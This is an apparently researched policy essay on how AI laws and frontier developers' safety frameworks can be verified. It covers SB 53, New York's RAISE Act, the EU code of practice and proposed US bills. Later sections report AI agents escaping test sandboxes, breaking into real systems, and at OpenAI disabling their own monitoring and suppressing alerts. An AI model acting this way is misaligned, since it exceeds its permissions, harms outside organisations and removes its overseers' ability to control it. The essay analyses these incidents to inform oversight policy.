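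Documents and observation can make up for some of the limits of interviews. Bamberger and Mulligan collected organisation charts and training materials, although a chart shows only that a post exists. For his later book, *Industry Unbound*, Waldman spent nearly four years on interviews, surveys and field observation. Researchers could also interview staff at companies whose websites they had already crawled, to check whether companies with powerful privacy officers track people less. Neither the officers nor the engineers can reliably report this themselves.

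### Preparing for the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk duties haven't started yet, so staff can describe only their preparations. In 2024, appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, ran two working groups with more than 15 corporate partners. One group interpreted the legal requirements, and the other translated them into engineering practice. appliedAI's *AI Act Governance* (2025) came out of these groups.

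The participants' problems closely resembled those in the privacy interviews. Technical staff struggled to interpret the law, and other staff struggled to judge technical evidence of compliance. Companies were also unsure how to divide the work and which skills they needed.

appliedAI recommends splitting the work between three groups. Senior managers set policies and oversee them. Infrastructure and data teams turn the policies into technical controls and reusable templates. The project teams that build each AI system apply the policies and must provide evidence of compliance before the system goes into use.

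This plan would at least make the duty hard for engineers to miss. But the people most eager to release a system would also supply much of the evidence for releasing it, and the colleagues who receive that evidence may struggle to evaluate it. "Before the system goes into use" could also mean the first week of design or the afternoon before launch. An early risk assessment can still affect which data the team collects. By the last afternoon, the company can realistically only delay the launch, make a small repair or write down why the risk is acceptable.

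Some companies may already have much of what the Act requires. A regulatory manager at the medical device maker Carl Zeiss Meditec told appliedAI that the company's quality management system already covered certain articles. She advised companies to compare their current arrangements with the Act and add whatever is missing. This is sensible and avoids duplicate paperwork, but it changes a product only if the comparison is honest and the missing piece is in the product, such as a log.

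Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee writing the European standards, said that some organisations claimed they could do nothing until the standards were ready, but he disagreed. People then expected the standards in early 2026. Most were still unfinished that October, so a company that waited for them could have lost well over a year.

appliedAI's plan is advice, and it is no evidence that a risk assessment has ever altered or stopped a release. To find out, researchers could ask about particular releases rather than about a company's usual practice: who wrote the assessment, when they wrote it, and what the team changed as a result. They could then compare the answers with dated records. If a maker of hiring software finished its assessment after the final version of the code, the assessment can't have shaped that version. If an engineer's task list cites the assessment as the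 reason for removing applicants' postcodes from the model, it probably did. Cancelled releases would be the hardest to study, because they leave no product to test, and researchers would again have to rely heavily on the people who say they stopped them.

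## Frontier AI developers and their published safety frameworks

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and a few recent laws apply specifically to these companies. The laws rely heavily on safety frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they will recognise dangerous abilities in their models and what they will do about them. Most companies keep their risk assessments internal, but American law requires the largest AI developers to publish their frameworks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so outsiders can ask what failed in each case.

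### Three laws built around a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Its stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The main section, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risk that a model evades oversight while the company uses it internally.

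The law is about catastrophes, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Counsel Stack. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in a public report when they release a new model. They must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

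SB 53 is unusual in making a company's own promises binding. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". But the developer decides what to promise, and a cautious lawyer would recommend promising "proportionate containment" rather than promising that no test computer will ever have internet access. A single connected computer would break the specific promise, whereas an official enforcing the vaguer one would have to argue about what is proportionate.

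New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same duty to write, follow and publish a framework. Kodama and Chen say New York requires more detail in the framework. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law.

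California and New York both considered mandatory third-party audits and dropped them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of the California bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final text also omits third-party audits and sets lower fines than the original proposal.

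The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information or access to models, or order a recall, until August 2026.

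| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow it | The same, in more detail | Adopt and follow it |
| Outside testing | Developer describes its approach | No compulsory audit | Independent evaluators for new models, unless a model is "similarly safe or safer" |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
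| Controls required | Those the developer promises | Much the same | Security good enough to meet a stated goal |

SB 53 comes closest to naming a mechanism when it requires a way for the public to contact the developer, which a web form would satisfy. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to protect their models at least against outside attackers without state backing and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The code sets no numerical standard for this protection and lets developers choose how to provide it.

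The code is also more specific about testing. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release and, where security allows, a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. An official could check the dates and the level of access without judging whether the developer's risk analysis was sensible.

### Little research and few penalties

Systematic research on whether developers follow their frameworks is hard to find. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles and calls it a "foundational but limited" regime. The analysis covers the law's text, so it can't show what any company did.

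Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups complained in a joint letter to the Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The groups want binding standards and compulsory audits, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the law does leave outsiders little to check. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. An investigator could learn more, because developers must keep the unredacted text for five years.

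No fine under SB 53 or the EU's general-purpose model rules seems to have become public by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the federal government has returned to the idea of outside audits, which both states dropped. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Anthropic's security tests

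Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had removed the safeguards that released models carry, which is standard in such tests. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one incident Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language.

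The instructions for these tests described a control that wasn't in place. Anyone could have found this quickly by using a program to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. SB 53 doesn't require that check unless the developer promises it in its own framework.

Detection was slow as well. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

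It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Since the reviewer was another Claude model, it could in principle have shared a blind spot with the models it was checking. METR's planned independent review could help settle whether it did.

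The seven-month delay shows a weakness in reporting deadlines, because SB 53's 15 days start only when the developer discovers an incident. A developer with poor detection can therefore overlook an incident for months and still meet the deadline. These four incidents may not have been reportable. Kodama and Chen's list of reportable events covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

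Better isolation would have prevented these break-ins, but it wouldn't have made the models trustworthy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Stan puts more weight on the faulty environment and says that the model believed what it was told. A separate incident supports Anthropic's harsher view of its own models. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so a check of the network would have found nothing wrong, but the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

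### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

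OpenAI had a sandbox, so an inspector using a checklist could have marked that control as present. The sandbox might even have passed a quick test of the connection, because the agents had to find a way out. Monitoring that an agent can switch off is also present but ineffective. In October, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring's coverage.

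California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

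No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can be based on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant. The state probably chose these laws largely for their remedies. A $1 million fine would have little effect on OpenAI, but the state is asking a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

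If the allegation about internal policies is true, staff didn't follow a written policy. SB 53 penalises that only if the policy is part of the published framework, which gives developers another reason to keep detail out of the framework.

| Case | What was supposed to happen | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four tests | No internet access | Missing control: the environment was online |
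| UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Internet access, with the model staying within its instructions | The model's own restraint |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents stay in the sandbox | Control that didn't work: the agents escaped |
| OpenAI's internal agents | Monitoring of what they do | Control that didn't work: agents could disable it |

None of these failures is known to have resulted from a missing document. This is limited evidence against process mandates, because an absent or careless risk assessment seldom leaves a visible trace. A good assessment might have led somebody to test the connection. Records also helped afterwards, since Anthropic could find the January incident only because it had kept the transcripts.

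### How far self-reported cases go

A single case can prove that a particular control can fail, or disprove an absolute claim, such as that agents can't escape a given sandbox.

The cases can't show how often controls fail. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but it deliberately searched broadly, and in many of those transcripts the model had no chance to attack anything. The earlier search found three in 141,000, but it was incomplete.

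Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because OpenAI's 80 cases cover various kinds of loss of control, while Anthropic's four are break-ins. A company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report and would look better than either, just as a careless device maker can have fewer recalls than a careful one.

OpenAI's disclosures may also be incomplete. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about.

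The cases also don't show what the laws achieved. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it didn't prevent that attack, but nobody knows how many such attacks there would have been without it.

### What an official could verify under the new proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much an official would see firsthand.

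Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version, which includes the familiar duty to write, follow and publish a framework. That version also gives the regulator 180 days to set minimum requirements for the framework, which would make it harder for developers to commit to almost nothing. Under the July text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed private verifiers would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. An official would therefore mostly read a framework and a verifier's assessment of it. Trahan has since revised the bill, which still sets no binding federal safety standards.

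Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Anyone could check whether a released model had been approved, but whether it deserved approval would depend on tests that private verifiers would again carry out. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent incidents like those of 2026, which happened during testing or internal use.

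The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and officials could run the tests themselves, which no other bill offers. The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Growth in capabilities is much harder to verify than an input such as computing power, which can be metered, because it depends on which benchmark one trusts. The draft's "meaningful human oversight" would raise the same difficulties as the oversight duty in the AI Act.

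*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor.

| Proposal | What an official could check | What would remain a judgement |
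|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | That a framework exists, meets minimum requirements and has been assessed | Whether the framework is adequate |
| MONITOR Act | That a released model has approval | Whether the verifier's tests were good enough |
| SAFE AI Act | Test results at first hand, and limits on inputs | How fast capabilities are growing, and whether oversight is "meaningful" |
| Amodei's plan | Test results, and the length of the wait | Which models are "much stronger" |

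Although the waiting period is a set number of days, an official would need access to the company's internal records to know whether engineers had quietly started using the new model before it ended, on day 20 for example, while evaluators inside the company could find out.

The SAFE AI Act, the strongest proposal, would also be slow to take effect. It would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028.

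### Immature methods, capture and silence

A law that requires specific controls could lock in methods that don't work well yet. Johnson reports testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a law had required such monitoring in 2025, every developer would have installed it, but agents might still have been able to switch it off. Methods are changing quickly, which is the usual argument for letting companies write their own plans.

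Four advocacy groups suing five developers go further, claiming in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that there is "no reliable method to control" these systems. If so, no required mechanism would be adequate, and only stopping or restricting development would help.

The objection is much weaker for isolation and logging, which computer security specialists have understood for decades. A law could require developers to keep agents under test from reaching outside systems, let them choose the method, and have someone else try to get past it. Such a test would reliably catch a mistake like the one in Anthropic's tests. It would be less useful against agents that find a flaw nobody knew about, so developers would also need monitoring that the agents can't alter.

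Critics of the proposals also worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term about Amodei's plan. A strict law could favour large companies by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford, although a revenue threshold like California's would spare many of them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Framework laws already allow a mild form of capture, since each company writes the rules that bind it.

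Penalties could also make developers less open. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, and other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce that risk, but researchers can't study them. Outside victims of an attack can still report what happened, as Hugging Face did in July, whether or not the developer does.
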